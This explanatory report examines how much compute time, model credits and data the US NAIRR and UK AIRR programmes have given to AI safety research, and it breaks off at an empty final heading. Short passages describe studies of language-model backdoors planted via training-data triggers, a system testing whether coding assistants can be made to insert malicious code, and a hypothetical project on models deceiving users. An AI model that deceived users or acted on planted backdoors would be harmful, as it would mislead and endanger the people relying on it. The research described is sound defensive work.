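# Counting computing time, model access and data as public support for AI safety research

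## What does it mean to support AI safety research in kind?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through their own behaviour or through how people use them. Governments support some of this research, partly with money and partly in kind. In-kind support means goods, services or access given to a research project instead of money. A team may get time on a public supercomputer, a prepaid account with an AI company, permission to examine the company's unreleased model, or a dataset prepared by a public agency.

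Such support is hard to count, because adding up research grants misses most of it and adding up government announcements may include far too much. The UK announced £300 million for public AI computers on the first day of its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*, published by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, quoted the science secretary on Britain's place as "a world-leader in AI safety". But the UK government's *AI open access call* of 2026, which offered time on one of those computers, was for fields such as fusion energy, materials science and medical research.

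### Grants and allocations

A cash grant goes to a university, where the lead researcher spends it on salaries, equipment, travel or rented computers within an agreed budget. An allocation is a right to use a set quantity of a named resource by a set date. The team cannot pay a student with it or take it to another supplier. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, the guidance for small projects on the British machines, states, "No funding is provided."

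Allocations therefore tend to supplement grants. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads the American scheme, describes it in a brochure as a complement to existing federal research funding. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tells applicants to list any funding they already have for the work and to apply only when they can start at once. It also names grant-proposal language as a common reason requests go wrong, since reviewers want a calculation of how much computing the experiments need.

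A researcher can have enough money but too little computing power, or the reverse. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing.

Under British subsidy rules, computing time can be allocated without anyone stating its value in money. A business that applies for computing time must state its project costs, because the award may cover only a fixed share of them, such as up to 70% for a small firm's feasibility study. Applying that limit requires putting a price on the hours. UKRI exempts academic organisations, so a university team can complete the application without stating a cost.

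### What researchers receive

Computing time is the most familiar form of in-kind support. Training a language model, or running thousands of experiments on one, takes many graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which most AI work runs). On Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol, a project gets all its hours at the start. Its members submit jobs to a shared queue, and the system deducts the hours each job uses from the project's balance. *How Isambard works*, a guide from the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), contrasts this with commercial cloud services, where customers pay as they go. Companies also donate time on their own clouds, usually as credits in dollars.

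Model credits are prepaid allowances for querying a company's AI model, stated in dollars at the company's own prices. The company charges by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word, and takes each query off the balance. One of the sample requests that Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, hold up as excellent is for OpenAI's GPT-4o model. It budgets for 50 million tokens sent and 75 million received each month, at $5 and $15 per million, and arrives at a request of $16,000 for the year. (The sample puts the monthly bill at $1,335. It should be $1,375, which makes $16,500 a year.)

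Credits buy a service that any customer could buy, whereas non-public model access lets researchers work with something the company does not sell, such as a model before its release, a version without the usual safety filters, or the internal numerical values that determine the model's output. Such access is called brokered when a government arranges it with the company. Brokered access may involve no payment, and it has no public price for comparison.

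Datasets and tools make up the rest. The contributions NSF lists include IBM's datasets and benchmarks (standard tests) for AI safety and trust, and software from the defence research agency DARPA with tools for robustness against adversarial attacks (inputs built to make a system fail). One team's use of a dataset doesn't leave less for others, so a provider can often post it online for anyone to use instead of awarding it to particular teams. Providers also lend staff to help with all of this. Staff time is in-kind support too, though providers rarely put a figure on it.

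### The American and British programmes

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) connects US researchers and teachers with computers, models, data and software from federal agencies, companies and non-profit organisations. NSF has led it since the pilot began in January 2024 and is now making it permanent. It has awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). Applicants at eligible US organisations can send a proposal of at most three pages through the NAIRR website at any time of year. At least two reviewers read each proposal. A committee with a representative of every resource provider, including companies, then matches successful proposals to resources, and may change the quantity or substitute another machine. According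 to Dahan and colleagues, applicants get a decision within three months, must finish their projects within twelve months and must make their results openly available. Trial projects of up to three months have a quicker route.

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the UK's set of public AI supercomputers. It consists of Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Zenith at the University of Cambridge, which Cambridge University Hospitals describes as the replacement for an earlier machine, Dawn. UKRI's guidance changed from Dawn to Zenith on 15 October 2026. The universities run the machines, while UKRI and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) decide who gets time on them. BIST took on this role when the former science department was broken up, a change set out in July in the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026). Researchers apply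 through an online portal. For small projects, which can use up to 10,000 hours on one GPU or the equivalent, a member of the delivery team briefly reviews each application and places it in one of three tiers. If there isn't enough computing time for every project, a partly random draw decides who gets it. Bigger projects have to wait for a dedicated call. When AIRR launched, the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government team that became the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), was also promised priority access.

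### Units and stages

A GPU-hour is one graphics processor (GPU) reserved for one hour, so ten processors reserved for ten hours make 100 GPU-hours. The supercomputer centre charges for what it reserves, regardless of how heavily the job uses it. BriCS's *Accounting* explains that a job on Isambard-AI that takes two of the four GPUs in a node (one of the linked computers that make up the machine) but all of its ordinary processor cores is charged for the whole node, because no one else can then use the other two GPUs.

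Bristol keeps its accounts in node-hours, each worth four GPU-hours, so an award of 10,000 GPU-hours appears in a project's account as 2,500 node-hours. Anyone who copies figures from both kinds of record into one column without converting them will be wrong by a factor of four. Chips also differ in speed. In another of Michael and Middelkoop's sample requests, the team finds that its model trains about twice as fast on Nvidia's H100 processor as on the older A100. GPU-hours measure time on a chip, so a total is a poor guide to the amount of research done unless the type of chip is also listed.

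Every quantity of in-kind support also belongs to one of three stages. A commitment is what a provider promises, an allocation is what a named project is awarded, and use is what that project consumes. The amounts can differ greatly from one stage to the next. NSF describes OpenAI's commitment to NAIRR for work on safety, evaluations and societal impacts as "up to" $1 million in credits, which sets a maximum but no minimum. In January 2026 Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause". A pause could mean that researchers had already used up the offer or that the company had stopped supplying it, which would give very different totals.

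Allocation and use also differ for more ordinary reasons, such as experiments failing or starting late and students leaving. At Bristol, a project loses any hours left in its account on its last day, so a team that is allocated 10,000 GPU-hours and uses 6,000 loses the other 4,000. Use can slightly exceed allocation, because BriCS lets a running job finish after the balance reaches zero. The allocation itself may change after the offer letter, since an AIRR project that has used more than 90% of a small award can ask once for an extra 50%.

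### Two senses of safety research

Safety research in the narrow sense is work on preventing harmful behaviour or misuse of advanced AI. The broad sense also includes work on the privacy, fairness, robustness and security of AI in general. Testing whether a language model will help a user build a weapon is safety research in both senses, while training a hospital's diagnostic software without exposing patients' records counts only in the broad sense. Some robustness research counts in both senses, such as work on prompts that get an advanced language model past its safeguards, but work on stickers that cause a car's camera to misread a road sign counts only in the broad sense.

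Official headings seldom follow this division. The University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024) reproduces the research areas from that year's call, which list "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy" as a single item. A count of projects under that heading would at best measure safety research in the broad sense. By January 2026, the nearest equivalent among NAIRR's focus areas covered AI methods that enable scientific discovery and improve "AI interpretability, security and trust". A chemistry project with no safety content in either sense might well apply under it. UKRI's list of possible topics for small AIRR projects includes resistance to adversarial attacks, bias and data privacy, alongside drug discovery and financial forecasting. Someone has to read the project descriptions one by one to find safety research in the narrow sense.

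### An invented project

Suppose a university team wants to find out when language models deceive their users and how an outside observer could detect the deception. This is safety research in the narrow sense, so it counts under either definition. The team receives a $300,000 cash grant, 100,000 GPU-hours on a public machine, $20,000 in model credits and a free dataset of conversations in which models gave misleading answers.

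The project is invented, but its size is realistic. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* describes a route, closed since January 2026, for projects of 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours. One of the American sample requests is for 50,000 GPU-hours plus 25,000 hours on another type of chip, and the $20,000 in credits is close to the $16,000 in the GPT-4o example. On Isambard-AI, 100,000 GPU-hours would occupy all 5,448 GPUs for about 18 hours, or eleven of them for a little over a year. A researcher with four GPUs of the same type would have to run them continuously for almost three years to use as many GPU-hours.

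| What the team receives | Amount | Entry in a grant database | Where else a record may exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash grant | $300,000 | $300,000 | University accounts |
| Computing time | 100,000 GPU-hours | None | The computer centre's accounts; the programme's list of awards |
| Model credits | $20,000 | None | The company's billing system |
| Dataset | One, free of charge | None | Possibly a download log |

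A grant database lists each award and its value in money, so for this team it shows only the $300,000. The other items may well be public. NAIRR, for instance, publishes each project's lead researcher, title, abstract and allocated resources on its website, as Michael and Middelkoop point out. But that is a separate list, with resources in several different units, and someone who searches only for grants will not find it.

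Some of the money behind the computing time does appear in grant records, but not under the research it supports. NSF's $35 million award for the NAIRR operations centre is listed under the San Diego Supercomputer Center and pays for a service to every field that uses AI. A reader would find nothing in that entry connecting it to a study of deception in language models.

The example leaves three questions open. The first is how much the hours, the credits and the dataset are worth. Only the credits have a dollar figure, and the company that supplied them set it. The second is who gave them. A government may have bought the machine that a university runs, and a company supplied the credits that a public programme passed on. The third is whether the value of these contributions, however estimated, belongs in the same total as $300,000 that the team can spend on people.

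## How much of the US National AI Research Resource has gone to safety research?

There appears to be no official count of the safety projects NAIRR has supported, or of the computing time or credits they received. NSF reports its totals for all fields together. Any estimate must therefore rely on the calls for proposals, the descriptions of individual projects and the terms on which companies contributed. On that evidence, safety research in the narrow sense is probably a small part of the programme. The share is larger in the broad sense, but how much larger depends on how one classifies many borderline projects.

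### The first call and its 35 awards

The programme began with an explicit request for safety work. In January 2024 the NAIRR Pilot issued instructions for a first call that emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". The phrase echoed President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which, according to FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support*, gave NSF 90 days to start the pilot. The instructions offered five examples of suitable research:

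- testing, evaluating and validating AI systems;
- making models more accurate and reliable while controlling bias;
- making trained models easier to interpret and better at protecting privacy;
- making models less vulnerable to adversarial attacks;
- assuring that a model's behaviour fits societal values and "obeys safety guarantees".

The last of these comes closest to safety research in the narrow sense. The others cover a lot of work that counts only in the broad sense, such as research on a hospital model that predicts less accurately for some ethnic groups than for others. Fit with the theme was the first of six review criteria listed, but the call also allowed reviewers to consider projects "secondarily" in health care, the environment, infrastructure, education or any other area of research.

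NSF and the Department of Energy announced the results on 6 May 2024. According to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024), 27 projects received time on NSF-funded computers and eight on the department's own systems, which included the Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge and experimental AI machines at Argonne National Laboratory. Some projects, such as studies of the safety and security of language models, matched the call closely. The announcement also listed projects to map disturbances in permafrost from satellite images, build an AI model for aquatic science and identify agricultural pests.

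The pilot could not support every good application. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* quotes NSF's director as saying that 50 projects had received positive reviews. Only 35 of them got computing time. Without a breakdown of the other 15 by subject, it is unclear whether projects in other fields displaced safety research or used capacity that safety applicants had left free.

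### Sorting the awards

Announcements by the Department of Energy and the institutions involved describe ten of the 35 projects clearly enough to classify.

Several of the ten are hard to classify. Srikumar's team at the University of Utah is looking for ways to compress language models without damaging what they have learned. NCSA, the Illinois supercomputing centre whose machines the team uses, describes the work as evaluating the accuracy, reliability, robustness and trustworthiness of compressed models. That is safety research in the broad sense, and it would count in the narrow sense if the team also checked whether compression removes a model's safeguards.

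Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI Projects Greenlighted in National AI Research Resource Pilot* (2024) describes two more difficult cases. One team is using human feedback to train robots. It wants to learn better reward functions, the scoring rules that determine which behaviour a system repeats, so that a robot's decisions match what people want. Developers use the same technique to make language models follow their users' intentions, which is a central concern of safety research, but the immediate product here is a more capable robot. The other team is building software that monitors intensive-care patients by video, and plans to find and correct biases by ethnicity and sex. (Stanford calls both awards "grants", although what the teams received was computing time. A reader could easily enter them in a tally as cash.)

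Project titles aren't enough to identify safety research either. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne to support new AI for science projects* summarises a project at Florida International University called "Building Reliable and Secure AI Surrogates". A surrogate is an AI model that replaces the slowest parts of a scientific simulation. The summary covers speed and computing power but doesn't explain what would make the surrogates secure. A second project, led from Argonne, has a better claim to be safety research. It studies federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. The third project simulates how water moves through 2,000 mountain slopes.

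The aquatic project seems to be the one at Virginia Tech (2024), where Karpatne is working with lake scientists and ecologists. The aquatic, permafrost and pest projects have no evident safety content.

| First-round project | Narrow sense | Broad sense |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of compressed language models | Borderline | Yes |
| Robots trained on human feedback | Borderline | Borderline |
| Privacy-preserving federated learning | No | Yes |
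| Securing medical imaging data | No | Yes |
| Intensive-care monitoring with bias correction | No | Borderline |
| AI surrogates for scientific simulations | No | Borderline |
| Water on mountain slopes | No | No |
| AI model for aquatic science | No | No |
| Permafrost mapping | No | No |
| Agricultural pest identification | No | No |

The narrow count is between zero and two of the ten descriptions, and the broad count is between three and six. Including the borderline cases therefore doubles the broad count.

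Scaling these figures up to all 35 projects would be a mistake. The Department of Energy mentions language model safety, privacy-protecting synthetic data and the detection of deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video) only as topics, without describing individual projects. The remaining 25 awards therefore probably contain most of the safety research, including nearly all of it in the narrow sense. Based on the ten descriptions, at least four of the 35 projects (11%) were not safety research in either sense, and at least eight were not safety research in the narrow sense, although the call's stated emphasis was safe AI.

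Counting projects also ignores how much computing time each one received. The Utah team received 20,000 hours on Delta, an NSF-funded machine. A project at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering received 50,000 GPU-hours on the same machine to improve AI vision models. If Utah's figure is also in GPU-hours, the vision project received two and a half times as much.

### How the aims changed

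Safety was the main theme only for the first call. The next one opened on the day of the awards and was to stay open until the pilot ended or its resources ran out, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *NAIRR Program*. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* lists 13 focus areas for it. Eight apply across fields, such as building open-source models or combining AI with simulations. The other five are specific domains: "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy", cancer treatment, farming and water, manufacturing, and the climate. One of the eight general areas, on research with sensitive data, includes methods for protecting privacy, so a team could do safety research in the broad sense without applying under the safety heading.

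The first 35 projects had received time on publicly funded machines. The May 2024 call also offered companies' resources, including OpenAI's. So the credits OpenAI set aside for safety research became available just as the programme stopped prioritising safety.

The programme's general goals changed more gradually. One of the pilot's original goals was "advancing safe, secure, and trustworthy AI in research and society", according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report on an NSF workshop. By April 2025 the corresponding goal was to "Advance public trust in AI", according to *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, slides by the office's director (Antypas, 2025). That September it became "advance AI interpretability, security, and trust" in *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*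 (2025), NSF's invitation to bid for the NAIRR Operations Center. The wording was the same a year later.

The pilot began under Biden's executive order on safe AI, while the 2025 document cites the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as the reason for making NAIRR permanent.

The new wording may not be worse for safety research. It drops "safe", and the word "safety" does not appear in the current goals, but it includes interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output. Many safety researchers work on interpretability because they hope to detect harmful behaviour before it happens. It is closer to the narrow sense than "public trust", which a programme could pursue through education alone. However, this is only one of four goals, and none of these documents sets aside a share of the computing time for it.

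### From 35 projects to over 800

NAIRR grew quickly after the first round. Antypas reports more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects by April 2025. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* gives a total of more than 600 research teams in early 2026, and NSF reported over 800 research projects in September 2026.

Bruch, writing for the San Diego Supercomputer Center in the same month, gives a figure of approximately 900, but it covers "research teams and educators". Teaching may account for the difference. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, keeps a copy of the NAIRR front page from March 2026 that shows more than 670 research projects and, separately, 67 awards for classroom use. Adding 67 to 800 gives 867, which is close to 900. Calculations of the share of safety research should exclude the classroom awards from the total.

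NAIRR has since grown to 800 projects, so the first call's 35 awards are only about 4% of the total. Even if all of them had been safety research, they would not show that NAIRR as a whole was a safety programme. How much of NAIRR has gone to safety research depends almost entirely on what the other 765 or so projects have worked on.

NSF has at least some of the data needed to find out. Antypas's slides include a chart of allocations by science category, in equivalent hours on Nvidia's A100 chip. But such categories usually follow academic disciplines, so a study of deception in language models would probably appear under computer science, along with a project to make the same models faster.

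The slides also show how easily a project can be counted twice. At the end of March 2025, 266 projects were using resources from government agencies and 172 were using resources from industry. Those figures add up to 438, more than the 350 approved projects, because some projects had access to more than one resource. A safety project that trained a model on a public machine and tested it with a company's credits would be counted in both figures. Cash could also be counted twice, since according to Antypas, NAIRR's researchers arrive with funding from 11 federal agencies as well as from foundations and non-profit organisations.

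### Safety projects that NAIRR has supported

Some of the later projects clearly are safety research in the narrow sense. One of those Antypas highlights, from the University of Washington, is about backdoors, which are hidden flaws that an attacker plants in a model, often by tampering with its training data. The model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a small pattern in an image, and then does what the attacker wants. Ordinary tests may miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to contain the trigger. The team's paper, "Effective Backdoor Mitigation Depends on the Pre-training Objective", concludes that whether developers can remove a backdoor depends partly on what the model was originally trained to do.

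Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette studied a related danger in AI coding assistants, which write software from a user's instructions. They built a system called MalInstructCoder to test whether an attacker could make an assistant insert malicious code while its output still looked normal. NSF reports that the team uncovered a new type of risk, in which the attacker targets the assistant rather than the software it writes. A programmer who trusted the assistant could then install the attacker's code without knowing it. The project counts as safety research in both senses because it concerns the misuse of a kind of AI system that many companies now depend on.

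NAIRR also supports the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, which lets researchers examine the internal computations of large language models.

The projects NSF has publicised can't be used to estimate safety's share of the whole programme. NSF chose them to show the range and value of its work, and such a selection will include a safety project or two whether safety makes up 3% of the awards or 30%. *NAIRR at 2 years* describes five projects, of which two (40%) count as safety research, the one on coding assistants and the Northeastern project. The other three cover crop pests, treatment plans for cervical cancer, and a simulated environment in which AI systems try to untie knots. Antypas's slides highlight four projects, of which only the backdoor study (25%) is clearly safety research in the narrow sense.

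### What companies set aside for safety

Some contributions from companies and non-profit organisations are for specified purposes, which offers another way to approach the question. NSF's list of partners gives dollar values for seven contributions.

| Partner | $ million | Purpose or form |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 30 | General support, including $24 million of cloud computing |
| Microsoft | 20 | Credits for its Azure cloud |
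| Datavant | 2.6 | Tools for linking records without compromising privacy, and staff expertise |
| Vocareum | 2.4 | Online notebooks and cloud resources for 20,000 students |
| OpenAI | up to 1.25 | Up to $1 million for research on safety, evaluations and societal impacts; up to $250,000 for colleges that serve Black and other minority students |
| OpenMined | up to 0.5 | Cloud credits for AI research with sensitive data |
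| Omidyar Network | 0.5 | Computing, staff time and expertise |
| **Total** | **up to 57.25** | |

OpenAI's $1 million in credits is the only contribution explicitly designated for AI safety, and it makes up 1.7% of the total. That share overstates support for safety in the narrow sense because the credits also cover evaluations and societal impacts, so a study of how chatbots affect schoolwork might qualify. Valuing the credits is a separate problem.

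Safety research in the broad sense could also include the contributions from Datavant and OpenMined, which both concern privacy. That would bring the total to $4.1 million, or 7%. But much of this money supports the use of privacy tools in other fields. OpenMined's *Two Years In* describes its main first-year project, at Concordia University Wisconsin, as privacy-preserving machine learning for student retention. The project used a method from safety research, in the broad sense, to study how universities keep their students.

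These percentages measure commitments, and safety projects may have received more or less. NSF's list doesn't prevent a team that studies backdoors from using Microsoft's credits or Nvidia's computers, and a few large safety projects that did so could easily have received resources worth more than OpenAI's $1 million.

A company's reputation also doesn't show whether the resources it contributes support safety research. Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-focused AI developer, offered ten climate change researchers access to its Claude model.

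The $57 million also leaves out every contribution without a stated dollar value. Some are relevant to safety, such as IBM's datasets for evaluating AI safety and trust, and Google's offer to collaborate on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Most are for general use. Amazon promised credits for at least 20 research projects, and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, offered 100,000 GPU-hours to help train a foundation model for science. The largest may be from Voltage Park, a cloud company, which NSF said would give one million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for research in science, engineering, health, climate and other fields. Each dollar of value assigned to one of those hours would add $1 million to the total and reduce OpenAI's share.

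A much larger estimate comes from UIDP, a membership organisation for universities and companies that collaborate on research. When NAIRR had made a little over 340 awards, UIDP put NSF's own investment at $30 million and industry's in-kind contributions at $80 million a year. It doesn't explain where the $80 million comes from. Presumably the figure includes some of the contributions that NSF lists without a price, but it may also use different prices for the rest. If the $80 million is right, OpenAI's entire offer for safety research was worth at most 1.25% of one year's contributions.

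Neither total includes the government's own machines, which supplied the computing time for all 35 of the first awards. *The NAIRR Pilot*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated the combined capacity of the initial resources at about 5,000 H100 chips, and warned that most of them would not be available to NAIRR year-round.

### The Operations Center

The $35 million that NSF awarded in September 2026 for the NAIRR Operations Center is the easiest large sum to mistake for safety research funding, because it is cash, it appears in NSF's grant records, and one of the programme's four goals mentions interpretability and security. But the 2025 invitation to bid bars the center from carrying out research projects itself, buying or operating the computers that researchers use, or running competitions to select and fund new resources.

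The award pays an average of $7 million a year to connect researchers with resources that other people provide. The center will run the NAIRR website, coordinate the agencies and companies that contribute, train users and answer their questions. NSF will review the center's performance after two years and may renew the award for another five years when it ends. Nothing NSF has published about the award supports dividing it equally among the four goals, which would credit $8.75 million to interpretability, security and trust.

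The center could make this question easier to answer. NSF has made it responsible for setting measures of success for NAIRR, and it will take over functions from the pilot. If applicants had to state on the application form whether their project was safety research, and the form defined each sense of the term, NSF could publish the number of safety projects and the hours they received. NSF would still have to check the answers, because applicants who think a safety label improves their chances will be tempted to use it.

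## What have the UK AI Research Resource and similar schemes given to safety research?

The UK has promised its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) guaranteed time on the AIRR supercomputers, which is a firmer commitment to safety than any of NAIRR's goals. However, the hours the institute has received and its share of the machines do not appear to be public. Other safety researchers can apply for small amounts of time, but AIRR's larger calls for applications have been for other subjects.

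### The first £300 million

The government set aside £100 million for AIRR in its 2023 Spring Budget. The £300 million it announced at the AI Safety Summit that November includes this sum, so adding the two announcements would count £100 million twice.

The £300 million was for AI research in general as well as safety, though the occasion and some of the wording could suggest it was all safety spending. UKRI wrote that the machines would support "critical work into frontier risk mitigation", meaning work to reduce the dangers of the most advanced AI. It expected the Frontier AI Taskforce to use its priority access to study how developers could build such systems safely. But it also promised a wave of AI discoveries in general, and access for universities and industry.

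The grant that pays for Isambard-AI is more specific. According to its project description, Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Schedule 4*, the money covers hardware, the site, electricity, security and staff for five years of research, with an optional sixth. One of the grant's purposes is to enable "research that informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety". The same clause covers research on any subject by universities, non-profit organisations and public bodies. Safety is the only research field the description names, but it does not reserve any of the machine for safety projects.

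Researchers also had to wait for most of the computing time. In 2023 UKRI expected Isambard-AI to be running by summer 2024. A small first phase opened on time, but the full machine did not start until July 2025. The first phase could do little. University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* reports that almost 60 projects used about 100,000 GPU-hours on it in roughly the first half of 2025, an average of around 1,700 each. Dawn, the smaller machine in Cambridge, was due to open sooner. Still, anyone who recorded £300 million of support for safety research in 2023 would have been counting a commitment, mostly to machines that nobody could use yet.

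The sums have since grown. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* (2026), a notice for the AI Open Access call, puts the investment in Isambard-AI and Dawn at over £350 million by 2030. DSIT, then the science department, committed over £1 billion in its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) to making AIRR 20 times as powerful by 2030, partly by buying cloud computing. Neither figure includes a stated amount for safety research.

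### What the open calls have asked for

The first big call for researchers came in June 2025, just before the full machine opened. UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) lists its four priority areas:

- fundamental AI research, especially embodied AI (AI that controls a physical body such as a robot);
- AI for biosciences;
- AI for discovering materials;
- AI for defence and national security.

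A safety team might have applied under the first or the last of these. A study of how language models deceive their users is fundamental AI research, and a study of whether they help people to build weapons bears on national security. But the team would have had only a week to make that case in a 17-question application form. A panel of AI researchers then judged how well each project matched its priority area. The call gave no sign that the government wanted safety proposals.

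Later calls were for larger projects and focused on the natural sciences. The AI for Science call offered between 200,000 and 1,000,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI and Dawn, according to UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* notice. *AI Research Resource Compute Opportunity*, from C2D3, a data science centre at Cambridge, gives the deadline as 21 December 2025 and describes the call as the first of a series.

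AI Open Access followed in 2026. It offers a wider range of awards, from 50,000 to 1,400,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI over six or twelve months. The largest award equals almost eleven days of the entire machine's time. Like the other AIRR routes, it provides no cash. Its priorities are engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research, quantum technology and "AI for scientific discovery".

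The last of these offers safety researchers their best chance, because UKRI includes new algorithms and software tools under it. A team that had invented a way to detect deception in language models could describe it as a new algorithm. That might not persuade the reviewers, who score each proposal on how well it fits the priorities. The reviewers are applicants to the same call, and each reads up to five other proposals. Many of those scoring a safety proposal would probably work in fields such as medicine or materials.

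AI Open Access also took over a subject from an earlier route for innovators, which had an indicative budget of 2,000,000 GPU-hours, enough for 13 to 40 projects at 50,000 to 150,000 hours each. UKRI particularly wanted proposals that served the government's five missions, one of which was "safer streets". That mission is about crime, so searching the calls for the word "safe" can return matches unrelated to AI safety.

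Small awards have fewer restrictions on subject. Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists two routes besides AI Open Access. Rapid Access offers small and medium-sized organisations up to 20,000 GPU-hours, and Gateway offers researchers up to 10,000. Both last up to three months. Gateway is for AI research and development in general, so a safety project could qualify without being described as something else. UKRI recommends Gateway to first-time users and to teams that want to test their code before applying for more time.

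This leaves a gap for safety researchers outside government. The invented deception project needs 100,000 GPU-hours, ten times the Gateway limit. The team could run a pilot study through Gateway, but would then have to compete in a call with other priorities, find a partner with its own allocation, or pay for computing elsewhere.

Some safety teams may have obtained computing time through the UK AI Research Resource (AIRR). Emma Hindley, the official responsible for AIRR, describes it as open to a wide range of research, including fundamental work on AI itself. "This is not about advancing specific areas, this is about advancing science," she told *Node to Node*, the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's podcast, in an episode recorded for the first anniversary of Isambard-AI. The machine had about 1,000 projects by then. The priorities of the calls suggest that few of the larger projects are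 safety research, but confirming this would require the project descriptions.

### Computing time for companies

AIRR also supports companies through the Sovereign AI Unit, a government fund of up to £500 million for British AI businesses. Each company can receive up to 1,000,000 GPU-hours. University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* names the first six to receive computing time without an equity investment:

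- Prima Mente, which uses AI to study biology and disease;
- Doubleword, which makes AI models cheaper to run;
- Cosine, which sells an AI coding assistant;
- Cursive, which builds AI for live online content;
- Odyssey, which develops AI that learns to predict how the world behaves;
- Twig, which designs and tests microbes in automated laboratories.

None of these descriptions mentions safety research in either sense. Companies may do some safety work on their own products. Cosine, for example, might test whether its assistant could be tricked into writing malicious code. But nobody could identify such work from the award, and most of the hours would still support product development.

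The closest thing to a safety category is "trust & assurance", one of six focus areas in Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*. The unit also lists the safe adoption of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) among four challenges for companies that want government contracts. Those contracts pay cash, so they would not count as in-kind support.

Companies want far more computing time than AIRR can supply. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports over 200 applications in three months, for more than 67 million GPU-hours. Isambard-AI would deliver about 47.7 million GPU-hours a year if all its GPUs ran without a break, so the companies had asked for the equivalent of the whole machine for nearly 17 months. Sovereign AI responded by doubling the computing available to them. Its summary of the applicants'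 projects includes cybersecurity tools, which may count as safety research in the broad sense but not in the narrow sense.

### UK AISI's guaranteed time

The strongest support for safety research is in the 2025 roadmap, where DSIT guaranteed "dedicated compute access" for UK AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit. DSIT expected UK AISI to use this computing time to evaluate foundation models (large models that developers adapt for many purposes), carry out red teaming and analyse the risks of the most advanced systems. Because UK AISI decides how to divide the time among its own projects, it doesn't have to compete in UKRI's calls, and a list of the winners could omit its work entirely.

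DSIT's description of the guarantee gives no number of hours or share of the machines, and it does not make clear which of the two the government has fixed. The difference will matter as AIRR expands. If UK AISI has a fixed share, a twentyfold increase in capacity would give it 20 times as much computing. If it has a fixed number of hours on today's chips, its share would fall to a twentieth of what it is now.

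UK AISI lists among its resources £66 million a year in funding and "priority access" to over £1.5 billion of computing in AIRR and the exascale programme, the government's plan for a much larger general-purpose supercomputer. The £1.5 billion figure covers entire machines that many other people use, so it doesn't measure what UK AISI receives from them.

Adding the two figures would give almost £1.57 billion, 96% of it for computing. It would also combine a one-year budget with an investment that lasts many years.

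A rough calculation shows how far off that total could be. One per cent of Isambard-AI's theoretical capacity is about 477,000 GPU-hours a year. A 2% share would give UK AISI around 950,000 GPU-hours, slightly less than the most that a single Sovereign AI company can receive, and a 10% share would give it 4.8 million. Those shares of the £225 million spent on Isambard-AI come to £4.5 million and £22.5 million, spread over the machine's life. The percentages are illustrative, and UK AISI may use other AIRR machines as well. Even the higher estimate is only 1.5% of £1.5 billion.

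Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* reports that AIRR access for startups would be worth around £20 million a year, an estimate that predates the doubling. There appears to be no equivalent estimate for UK AISI.

Priority access can have some value even if the institute uses few hours, because urgent work doesn't have to wait. Its value depends on how busy the machine is. When Isambard-AI had spare capacity, going to the front of the queue made little difference. Simon McIntosh-Smith, director of the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, told the centre's podcast that the machine is now "full all the time", and every call attracts requests for far more time than is available. AIRR's terms allow the government to pause other users' projects to make room for high-priority work, although UKRI doesn't name UK AISI as a beneficiary.

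Some of UK AISI's computing time may also support work that isn't research. The Isambard-AI grant defines research by the Frascati Manual, the OECD's guide to research statistics, which covers work that adds to knowledge and excludes routine testing. Inventing a test for dangerous behaviour would clearly qualify. Running the same test on each new model before its release might not, even though it could do as much to prevent harm. Both could be included in a tally of all public support for AI safety, but a tally of safety research would need to separate them.

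The government should be able to answer at least some of these questions. The computer centre's accounts must show how much time UK AISI's projects have used on Isambard-AI. Hindley also mentioned an official analysis of the value the machine had created, done before it was full. She called the value "huge" but gave no figures.

### Two safety projects on Isambard-AI

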